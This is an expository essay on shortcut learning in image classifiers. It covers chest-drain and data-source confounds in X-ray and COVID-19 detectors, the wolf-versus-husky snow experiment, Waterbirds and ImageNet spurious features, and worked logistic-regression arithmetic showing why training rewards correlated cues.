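*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH images to reproduce a well-known X-ray classifier. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every case of collapsed lung in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

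The researchers also tried to find the problem without relying on a radiologist to spot it. They used a simple algorithm to cluster the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal activity, then compared the clusters with the most and the fewest errors. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster.

By itself, this doesn't prove that the network responded to drains. Doctors may be more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see. But a drain lets the lung expand again, so a treated collapse can be harder to see than an untreated one. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), citing Oakden-Rayner's work on the labels, points out that some of the NIH images with positive labels were taken after treatment. So a classifier that used only the lungs might do worse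 on the images with drains.

Earlier researchers had found that classifiers detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other, and drains were not equally common in men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference in AUC between the sexes with the natural distribution of drains in CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays. The difference was no longer significant when the data were balanced by the presence of drains, which is hard to explain unless drains affected the classifier's performance. Some researchers now treat the drain as a standard test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for instance, describes training sets built so that 75% of the collapsed lungs come with a drain.

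The patients without drains are also in the most danger, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. Zech and colleagues had already described in their 2018 paper how a classifier that relied on drains could label an emergency patient's collapsed lung as normal because nobody had yet treated it. They added that classifiers relying on common medical practice might generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

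Suppose that in every hospital 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and so do 5% of the other patients. A classifier that detects only drains would then have an AUC of 0.875 at every hospital. Among patients without drains, its AUC would be 0.5, because it gives all of them the same score. Testing it at more hospitals would not reveal this, but testing it separately on patients with and without drains at a single hospital would.

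Portable scanners raise the same problem for pneumonia. Clinicians order a portable X-ray when a patient is too ill to get out of bed, and Zech notes in a blog post that this practice is consistent across hospitals. A classifier that gave portable X-rays higher scores would therefore probably keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital. But the clinician already knew how ill the patient was and ordered the X-ray to find out what was in the lungs.

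### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Few images of the new disease were available, and several groups took all their positive cases from one source and all their negative cases from another. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. In Zech's pooled images, predicting pneumonia from the source alone gave an AUC of 0.861. If the source completely determines the label, a network could reach an AUC of 1 by identifying the source, without detecting any disease.

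DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as these groups. Their first data set took its COVID-19 cases from an online collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cut from figures in scientific papers, and its negative cases from the 112,120 NIH images. The second, meant to be fairer, took its positive and negative images from two collections published by the same research team in one region of Spain. They trained networks on each data set and tested them on both.

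According to DeGrave and colleagues, the networks trained on the first data set had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that set and 0.76 on the second. For the networks trained on the Spanish images, the average fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported in a news item that accuracy fell by half. More exactly, the first group of networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The networks trained on the Spanish images lost even more, so taking images from one region had not solved the problem.

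The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. They made this check because COVID-19 might have looked different in the two data sets, which could explain the gap without shortcuts. Authors tend to publish X-rays with obvious signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap also remained with simpler networks.

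They then edited X-rays by hand. When they moved the side marker from a COVID-19 image to one without the disease, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the second image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The reverse swap lowered the score of the COVID-19 image, although the network still classified it as positive. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which showed that the marker's effects were far larger than would be expected from a random swap. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the score.

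Unlike Zech's heat map, this experiment directly tested the disease classifier's response to a marker, but it involved very few images. When the researchers repeated the swap on a second pair, whose markers had not stood out in the saliency maps, the effect was no larger than that of random patches. So the network used some markers in some images, but the experiment does not establish that it diagnosed COVID-19 by reading markers.

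The data also contained real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained image-generating networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble X-rays with it. The generators clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the edges of the image. A classifier could have learned from any of these differences.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that shortcuts may explain even some of the 0.76 achieved on the external test. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, with AUCs of at least 0.949 at new hospitals. If either property was associated with COVID-19 in both data sets, a classifier could use it and still do well on the external test.

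A shortcut can raise a classifier's score on external data only if its correlation with the disease also holds there, and the researchers' counts show this for patients' sex but not for the direction of the X-ray. Front-to-back images made up 58% of the Spanish COVID-19 collection and only 5% of the Spanish negatives, but in the first data set they made up 26% of the COVID-19 collection and 40% of the NIH images. A classifier that used only the Spanish pattern would have done worse than guessing on the first data set. In both data sets, the COVID-19 collections contained about eight percentage points fewer women than the negative ones, but a difference of that size gives an AUC of only about 0.54. The researchers found that differences in patients' positions also carried over between the data sets, and these may have mattered more. Their conclusion that only a minority of the networks' performance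 came from real signs of COVID-19 is plausible, but they did not measure how much each shortcut contributed to the external score.

These classifiers probably harmed few patients. The Allen School reported that at least one such system, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. It also quoted DeGrave's view that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

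Better data could produce steadier results. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a network with an AUC of 0.82 on its internal test and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external collections. Judged only by internal scores, it would have looked much worse than DeGrave's networks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness, and tests whether that property alone could separate positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast both did so in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals.

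### Newer chest X-ray models

Many recent X-ray models are trained like CLIP, by matching images with radiologists' reports instead of learning from a fixed list of diagnoses. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models for the drain shortcut. They checked whether each model matched an X-ray more closely with a phrase naming collapsed lung or with one meaning "no findings". They ran one test in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and another in which none did.

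Five of the six models detected collapsed lung better when the patients had drains. The differences ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, could hardly detect the condition at all (its AUC on a separate set of X-rays was 0.45), so its result does not show that it avoided the shortcut. Learning from reports did not remove the problem, perhaps because a report on a patient with a drain is likely to mention the collapsed lung as well. The comparison has the same weakness as the original one, since patients with and without drains may differ in other ways.

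Large gaps between internal and external accuracy also persist. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a conventional network for tuberculosis that was nearly perfect on held-out images from its own source but much less accurate on two external collections. Using a different type of network may not be enough to prevent this drop. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no type was consistently robust to a change of source.

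In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for X-ray classifiers, however, every method scored higher on external NIH images than on the internal test. The organisers warn against reading much into this, because the external set was small and radiologists had confirmed its labels after software had picked out likely cases from the reports. Zech and colleagues had noted in 2018 that a classifier trained on noisy labels might do better on an external set of clear, carefully labelled examples. Whether a classifier passes an external test can therefore depend on how difficult that test is compared with the internal one.

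Newer models also still encode much about where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured how closely each pair of 18 large models agreed in their internal representations of 2,500 chest X-rays. The source collection accounted for 48% of the variation in agreement from one X-ray to the next, and the medical findings for 10%. Some of the source's share overlaps with that of other properties, such as the angle of the X-ray, but the source still explained far more than the findings after the researchers allowed for this. Zech and colleagues had seen something similar in their network for identifying hospitals, where images differed more by hospital system than by pneumonia.

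However, a model may contain information that doesn't affect its diagnoses. Sourget and colleagues could infer age, sex and race from the models' internal activity, but could not conclude that the models used them as shortcuts. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) cautions that the source of an image is also a rough stand-in for the hospital, because one collection may include several hospitals and have its own way of processing files.

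Doctors can spot a drain or a metal token once they know to look for it, but some correlates may be impossible for a person to see, because networks can also recognise properties of a patient that radiologists cannot reliably read from the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to look for reliance on such properties. It tests a network that detects fluid around the lungs by comparing the image regions that most affect its output with those that most affect two other networks. One of these is trained on data balanced by sex, and the other is trained to recognise the patient's sex. If the tested network's regions resemble those of the sex classifier more than those of the balanced network, it may be using sex as a shortcut. The evidence is correlational, but the method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what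 the shortcut looks like.

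## Did the wolf detector learn snow, and was it meant to?

Unlike the skin and X-ray classifiers, which were serious attempts at diagnosis, the wolf detector was meant to be bad. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to find out whether people could spot the fault in a classifier, so they needed one whose fault they already knew. They state that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally".

They picked the 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, a network Google had already trained to recognise objects, and trained a logistic regression on the activity of one of its early layers. A logistic regression multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, in this case the probability of "wolf". They then tried the classifier on 60 more images. It predicted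 "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" if there wasn't, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

### What the students noticed

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with explanations and answered the questions again.

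The explanations came from LIME, the method the paper introduced. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple formula that predicts those outputs by giving each patch a weight, and highlights the patches that contribute most to the answer.

After seeing the explanations, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. (Three independent evaluators read the answers, and the majority decided whether each student had mentioned it.)

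The sample is small, as the paper acknowledges, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, though probably not 13 of them. The experiment tests the students and LIME more than it tests the classifier. The evidence that the classifier relied on snow comes from the 60 extra images, for which the paper describes the pattern but gives no count.

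### Snow, or anything pale?

"Snow" may be too specific for what the classifier responded to, much as "ruler" was too broad for the scale bars. The paper's description of the rule includes a light background at the bottom of the picture, so pale sand might have worked as well. LIME can't settle this, because greying out a patch of snow removes both the snow and the brightness. The paper mentions a similar limitation, that no selection of patches could explain why a classifier would label sepia photographs "retro".

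The choice of an early layer also suggests that the classifier responded to brightness. Early layers respond to small, simple patterns such as edges, which make it easier to detect pale areas than snow, let alone wolves. The safest conclusion is that the classifier relied on a pale background, which was always snow in its training photographs.

### A reversed intention and borrowed features

The teams that wanted to detect disease were unhappy to discover that their classifiers relied on a ruler or a hospital, but Ribeiro and colleagues intended theirs to rely on snow. When it classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, it was doing what they had hoped. If it had learned to recognise wolves by their faces instead, it would have been useless for the experiment.

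Training, however, rewarded the classifier for matching the labels "wolf" and "husky", and the researchers got the snow detector they wanted only through their choice of photographs. A careless team that chose the same 20 photographs hoping to detect wolves could have ended up with the same weights. If the makers' purpose determines a classifier's function, these two identical classifiers would have different functions.

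The 20 photographs were used only to set the weights, which determine how much each of Inception's features counts towards "wolf". The features themselves came from Inception's earlier training on other images and did not change. If one of them responds to pale, smooth areas, it already did so before this training.

The weighted sum of these features is also a direction in the network's activity, so it counts as a new learned feature. To work out what the "snow feature" is for, we therefore have to consider two stages of training. Inception's original training produced the component features as the network learned to sort photographs of many kinds of object, and the wolf training then combined them to match 20 labels.

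### Does it happen when nobody plans it?

The most famous unplanned case is a story about tanks. The army trains a neural network to recognise tanks among trees, and it seems to work until somebody realises that the photographs with tanks were taken in different conditions from those without. In some versions the network has learned to detect the weather, and in others the time of day.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the tank story probably never happened. In an online discussion called *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the earliest source anyone could find was from 1992, and a 1998 retelling already warned that the story might be apocryphal. *Detecting Tanks* quotes the 1992 version, which calls the story a "legend". It also rules out a real data set as the possible origin, because the story was already in print.

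The mechanism is plausible, which is probably why people keep repeating the story. But nobody who repeats it can say how many photographs there were, or whether anyone tried the network on tanks in different weather. The wolf experiment is much better documented, but people who cite it can also leave out an important detail. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) cites it for the claim that recognition models can rely on the background instead of the object, and doesn't mention that the experimenters had arranged for this to happen.

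Wildlife cameras provide some real evidence. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from camera traps. These stay in one place and fire automatically when they sense heat or movement, so no photographer chooses the scene and the background hardly changes between pictures. They trained a network to identify animals at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.

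Each location had its own mix of species, so recognising the place would have helped the network guess the animal, just as recognising the hospital helped with pneumonia. But the new locations also differed in lighting, camera and viewpoint. To see how much the surroundings mattered, the researchers trained and tested another network on pictures cropped to the animal. Its error rate was 8.14% at old locations and 19.56% at new ones, which reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. This fits the idea that the background was part of the problem but doesn't prove it, because cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture, and about half the gap remained with most of the scenery removed.

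Beery and colleagues also gave three photographs of cows to a commercial tagging service. The service recognised the cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For the two pictures taken by the sea, "cow" was not among its top five labels. Many people cite this example, but three photographs are only an illustration.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues isolated the background by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes to make their Waterbirds data set. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, so the researchers had enough unusual combinations to measure.

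A network trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by how common they were in training. Its accuracy was 60.0% on the combination where it did worst. The average stayed high because the unusual combinations were rare and so counted for little. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

A rule that looked only at the background would have an average accuracy of 95% but get every unusual combination wrong. The network got most of them right, so it was using the bird as well as the background. After one pass through the training images, however, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and only 6.7% on the worst combination. At that stage it was close to being a pure background detector.

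Waterbirds still contained some exceptions to learn from, whereas the wolf photographs contained none. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested what happens without them. They trained one network on all the Waterbirds training images and another only on those where the bird matched its background. The accuracy on the worst combination was 74.9% for the first network and 33.4% for the second. (The first figure is higher than Sagawa's 60.0%, presumably because the training settings differed.)

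Even the second network learned something about birds, despite the perfect correlation in its training data. It classified 68.4% of all test images correctly, while a rule based only on the background would have managed 50%. The wolf detector apparently learned nothing useful about wolves, perhaps because it had only 20 photographs and a fixed set of simple features, while the bird networks had thousands of images and could adjust their features.

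### Bird feeders in ImageNet

Researchers planted the correlation in Waterbirds, as they did with the wolves, but Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found unplanted ones in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They call a feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a category when the object is absent. They found 322 harmful features across 233 of the categories.

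For each category, they split one network's activity just before its output into components that vary across the training photographs. They then altered a plain grey image to increase one component as much as possible. For "hummingbird", one of the resulting images showed a bird feeder and no bird. A researcher looked at ten components per category, together with training photographs and heat maps, and marked the components that responded to something other than the object. A second person checked the marked ones.

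The training photographs explain the feeder. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The researchers then collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and found examples that four networks all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these showed bees on a feeder, even though ImageNet has a category for bees. Similarly, the networks mistook graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

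A network's response to a feeder without a bird is better evidence than the camera-trap results, because there is no bird to explain the answer. An ordinary test can miss the fault, since also responding to feeders lowers a network's score only if the test includes feeders without birds.

To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the features and collected 75 photographs for each that showed the feature without the object. They then measured how well a network's scores separated these photographs from real pictures of the category. One network trained only on ImageNet had an average AUC of 0.850. A version first trained on a larger ImageNet, which has a separate category for bird feeders, reached 0.917. These figures don't measure how common such mistakes are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified.

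### Do current vision models still rely on backgrounds?

Roder and Schweighofer also gave the Waterbirds test to three general-purpose models without training them on it. On the worst combination of bird and background, CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, was right 31.5% of the time, and SAM 3, which finds objects from a description, was right 38.0% of the time. Qwen3-VL, which can reason in words about a picture, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background, but did much worse without that instruction. Nobody had deliberately paired birds with scenery for these models, so they presumably picked up the correlation from the enormous image collections they were trained on.

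The same models did much better with dogs. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make pictures of four breeds in six settings. In one version of their test, nearly all the training pictures of corgis are in snow and nearly all those of dachshunds are in jungle, and the test pictures swap the two. Roder and Schweighofer ran six versions. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures scored between 34.5% and 89.1% on the worst combination of breed and setting across the six versions. CLIP's lowest score was 79.6%, and Qwen3-VL's was 72.8%.

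They suggest that the general-purpose models were trained on a great many pictures of dogs, in which the breed had no strong connection with the setting. That seems right, and it would mean that a model can rely heavily on the background for one kind of animal and very little for another, depending on its training pictures.

Backgrounds explain only some drops in accuracy, however. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, masked regions of images to see which ones CLIP had used. The background was responsible for only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet photographs. Far more often, CLIP relied on the right object but confused it with something similar, such as a chimpanzee with another ape. Yet when the researchers used an image editor to put objects from 33 categories into new settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average. It hardly changed in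 some categories and fell by more than 50 points in others.

These two findings are compatible. Most ImageNet objects appear in their usual surroundings, where relying on the background tends to give the right answer, so counting errors will miss most of the reliance. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that CLIP identified correctly from the water around it. The 23.78-point fall may overstate the effect, though, because an image editor can distort the object while changing the scene.

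In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) sorted real photographs instead of editing them. For each type of object, they listed things that often appear near it, then asked chatbots that accept images whether the object was present in photographs with and without those things. The open model Qwen3.5 recognised objects in 96.9% of everyday scenes with the usual accompaniment and 86.4% of those without it. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 88.0% and 67.6%.

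The accompaniment could also make these conversational models report an object that was absent, the same mistake as with the bird feeder. When the object was absent, Qwen3.5 reported it in 6.8% of the scenes with the accompaniment and 0.3% of those without. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 11.2% and 1.4%.

For each object, the researchers kept whichever accompaniment made the biggest difference, so these averages describe strong cases rather than typical ones. The open models they tested were small, with at most 11 billion weights, and larger ones may do better. Naming the misleading accompaniment in the question, which the researchers tried with three of those models, did not reliably close the gap.

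## Why does training reward the correlate?

Training strengthens any feature that helps a classifier's outputs match the labels, so skin classifiers learned to detect rulers and X-ray classifiers learned to identify hospitals without explicit instruction. A classifier with only two cues shows how this works and is small enough to calculate by hand.

Suppose that half the images in a large collection show malignant skin lesions and half show benign ones. A ruler appears beside 90% of the malignant lesions and 10% of the benign ones, so its presence or absence matches the label in 90% of the images. (Rulers are much less informative than this in the public skin images.) The lesion's appearance, malignant or benign, matches the label in 80%. Within each class the two cues are independent, so a cancer that looks benign is as likely to have a ruler beside it as any other cancer.

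The classifier is a logistic regression, like the wolf detector. It codes each cue as +1 (ruler present, lesion looks malignant) or −1 (no ruler, lesion looks benign) and calculates a score:

score = (ruler weight × ruler) + (lesion weight × lesion)

The classifier estimates the probability of malignancy as 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a positive score gives a probability above 50%, and the classifier labels the image "malignant". The loss on an image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. Both weights start at zero, so every image gets a probability of 50% and the average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693.

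### How a cue earns its weight

The training algorithm lowers the average loss by changing each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. In logistic regression, each image pushes each weight up if the cue matches the label and down if it doesn't. The size of the push is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label, which at the start is 0.5 for every image. The average push on the ruler weight is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and on the lesion weight it is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. (The gradients are −0.4 and −0.3, since the loss falls as the weights rise.) The ruler weight therefore grows faster from the first step.

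Gradient updates strengthen a classifier's reliance on cues that help reduce the loss. A cue helps when it matches the label, whatever the reason for the match.

In 100 typical images, the ruler and the lesion both match the label in 72, only the ruler does in 18, only the lesion does in 8, and neither does in 2. The cues agree with each other in the 72 and the 2, and these images raise both weights equally, by 0.35 when averaged over all 100. The other 26 images, where the cues disagree, add 0.05 to that average for the ruler and subtract 0.05 for the lesion. They therefore account for the whole difference between the ruler's 0.4 and the lesion's 0.3.

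### The finished classifier

As the classifier becomes more confident in its correct answers, the pushes from those images shrink, and the weights settle where the pushes cancel out. Rulers are nine times as common beside malignant lesions as beside benign ones, so a ruler should multiply the odds of malignancy by nine. A malignant appearance is four times as common in malignant lesions (80% against 20%), so it should multiply the odds by four. Logistic regression adds weights to get the logarithm of the odds, so the best weights are the logarithms of these factors, ln 9 (2.20) for the ruler and ln 4 (1.39) for the malignant appearance.

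This table gives the lowest loss the classifier could reach with each set of cues, and its accuracy before and after rulers stop being correlated with cancer.

| Cues used | Average loss in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when rulers are unrelated to cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Lesion only | 0.500 | 80% | 80% |
| Ruler only | 0.325 | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 0.252 | 90% | 50% |

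Training leads the classifier to use both cues because that gives the lowest loss. But because the lesion's 1.39 is smaller than the ruler's 2.20, the ruler always determines the classification, and the lesion changes only the classifier's confidence. In a clinic that put rulers beside a random half of its lesions, this classifier would be right half the time, and its average loss would be 0.880, higher than before training. The lesion-only rule would still be right 80% of the time.

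A benign-looking lesion beside a ruler gets a score of 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which corresponds to a 69% chance of malignancy. This estimate is correct for the training images, in which rulers mostly accompany cancers. Out of every 100 images, 13 show a benign-looking lesion beside a ruler, and 9 of those 13 lesions are cancers.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* applies this explanation to shortcut learning in general. It argues that ordinary training fits a classifier's probabilities to the prevalence of disease in each group, such as patients with and without chest drains. One of its networks had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drains and collapsed lungs occurred together. On images with only one of the two, the AUC was 0.23, so the network usually ranked a patient with only a drain above a patient with only a collapsed lung. Adjusting the scores separately for patients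 with and without drains, without retraining the network, raised this AUC to 0.73. The network had therefore learned something about lungs as well, much as the ruler classifier keeps its lesion weight of 1.39.

The small classifier also reproduces a pattern from the Heidelberg scale-bar test. If every image has a ruler, the classifier labels every lesion malignant, so its specificity is zero. Its AUC is still 0.8, the same as for the lesion-only rule.

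### When the correlation is perfect

In the 20 wolf photographs, the animal always matched the label because the label described it, and snow also matched every time. We can model this by assuming that both cues match the label in 100% of the images.

The two cues now have the same value in every training image, so the score depends only on the sum of their weights. Snow and animal weights of 3 and 0 give the same outputs, and so the same loss, as weights of 0 and 3 or 1.5 and 1.5. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the data separates the two cues, so more photographs of the same kind would not help.

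Something other than the labels must then determine the weights. If both weights start at zero and both cues have the same coding, their gradients are equal throughout (0.5 at the first step), so the weights stay equal and the classifier gives a husky in snow a 50% probability of being a wolf. If snow is instead coded as ±2 rather than ±1, as a crude stand-in for a cue that fills more of the picture, its gradient is always twice that of the other cue. Its weight therefore ends up twice as large, it contributes four times as much to the score, and the classifier labels the husky in snow a wolf. The same recoding would have made no lasting difference to the 90% ruler, because the labels there determine a single best pair of weights, and training would have settled on half the ruler weight.

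In principle, one photograph of a wolf on grass would be enough to break the tie. With 21 photographs, a snow-only rule could not get its average loss below 0.19, while a rule based on the animal could get arbitrarily close to zero.

The loss rewards whatever improves agreement with the labels. Only images where the cues disagree can favour the target over the correlate, and even those may favour the correlate on balance. In the ruler example, the ruler predicts the label in 18 of the 26 images where the cues disagree, and the lesion does so in only 8.

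A person can reason that adding snow to a photograph of a husky would not make the husky a wolf. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, use this kind of hypothetical change to define spurious features. Grass may predict the label "dog" very well, but adding grass to a picture isn't enough to make that label correct. A fixed training set doesn't include such changes unless somebody adds them.

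### Simple cues and prominent cues

The two-cue classifier leaves out the fact that neural networks have to build their cues from pixels. Some cues are much easier to build than others, and this affects which ones a network uses.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures where these properties conflicted. Three quite different types of network all classified by colour almost 100% of the time. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks used size instead.

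To explain why networks learned some properties in preference to others, the researchers measured how large a network had to be to learn each property by itself. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. The ranking fits this theory, although four properties are limited evidence. The theory would also explain why a classifier might learn "pale background" before it learned anything about a wolf's face.

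This preference can be strong enough to make a network ignore good evidence. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks learned to classify these images perfectly. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change their answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

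In that experiment, ignoring the vehicles did not lower accuracy in training. Shah and colleagues therefore ran another with artificial data, in which the simple cue was the less reliable one. A single cut-off on that cue could predict the label 95% of the time. Each of the other cues could predict it 100% of the time, but only with a more complicated rule, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along a line. Networks trained on the complicated cues alone reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with the simple cue as well got only about 95% on new data, and about 50% once the researchers scrambled that cue, so they were using nothing else.

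That goes beyond the ruler example, where training rewarded the correlate because it was the better predictor. But these data were built to have one very simple cue among very complicated ones. Networks trained on Waterbirds, which has real birds and backgrounds, used both the bird and the background.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one of their artificial data sets, the intended cue matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's values were 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would.

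They found a similar effect in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a standard image network favoured the larger object even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. In a version of Waterbirds where the bird matched the label 99% of the time, the network relied on the background far more than the background's predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate about birds in the wrong setting. Snow covers a large part of a photograph, and traces of a hospital's equipment can cover a whole X-ray, so both are probably highly available. A ruler is smaller, but its evenly spaced edges form a simple pattern.

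According to Hermann and colleagues, linear models, such as the two-cue logistic regression, showed little of this bias. Adding one layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. This is consistent with the 90% ruler example, where the ±2 coding made no lasting difference. But linear models are not always safe, as the ±2 coding of snow shows.

The training algorithm matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns different features at more even rates. The task was to recognise digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. Standard gradient descent favours the dominant cue, so it did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and the digit was dominant, but worse when the pixel was bright enough to dominate.

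### How much contrary evidence is enough?

If images where the cues disagree are the only evidence for the target, their number should matter a great deal. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed this mathematically for a small nonlinear network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share of the examples.

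They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If the share of examples that conflict with the shortcut is close enough to zero, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut.

In their simulations with a larger share of conflicting examples, the network learned the real rule later in training but kept the shortcut in a separate set of units. In a simplified version with one unit, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at the logarithm of the odds that it is right. For a shortcut that fails in 10% of examples, this is ln 9, or about 2.20, the same as the ruler's weight. The real rule then grows at a rate that rises with the share of conflicting examples. Their formula gives a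 rate of about 0.40 when the share is 10%, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%.

The ruler example shows where this late growth comes from. If the ruler weight reached 2.20 while the lesion weight was still zero, the push on the lesion weight would fall from 0.3 to 0.108, because the ruler would already predict most of the labels correctly. Half of the remaining push would come from the 10% of images where the ruler is wrong. The classifier would give the correct label a probability of only 10% in those images, so each would push nine times as hard as an image where the ruler is right.

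*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a related condition for early training. The network learns the shortcut faster than the intended cue if the shortcut's strength, discounted for its imperfect correlation with the label, is still greater than the intended cue's.

More data can also help if the new images include some conflicts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest message that conveys both the rule and the labels that the rule fails to predict. A complicated rule takes longer to describe, but it only has to be described once, while better predictions shorten the rest of the message more with every image added. In the ruler example, adding the lesion to the ruler lowers the loss by 0.073 per image. If describing a lesion detector added 1,000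 units to the message on the same scale, better predictions would offset that after about 14,000 images. If the ruler were perfectly correlated with the label, adding the lesion would not lower the loss, and no number of images would be enough.

They tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue to whether a digit was below or above five. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape. Across this and a second set of experiments, the training-set sizes at which networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. The theory assumes an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of cues in between.

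The second set of experiments shows that more data alone does not always prevent shortcuts. The images also had small watermarks that predicted the label very well but were hard to learn because there were many patterns to memorise. The networks classified images by shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but used the watermarks instead when more data made those patterns worth learning.

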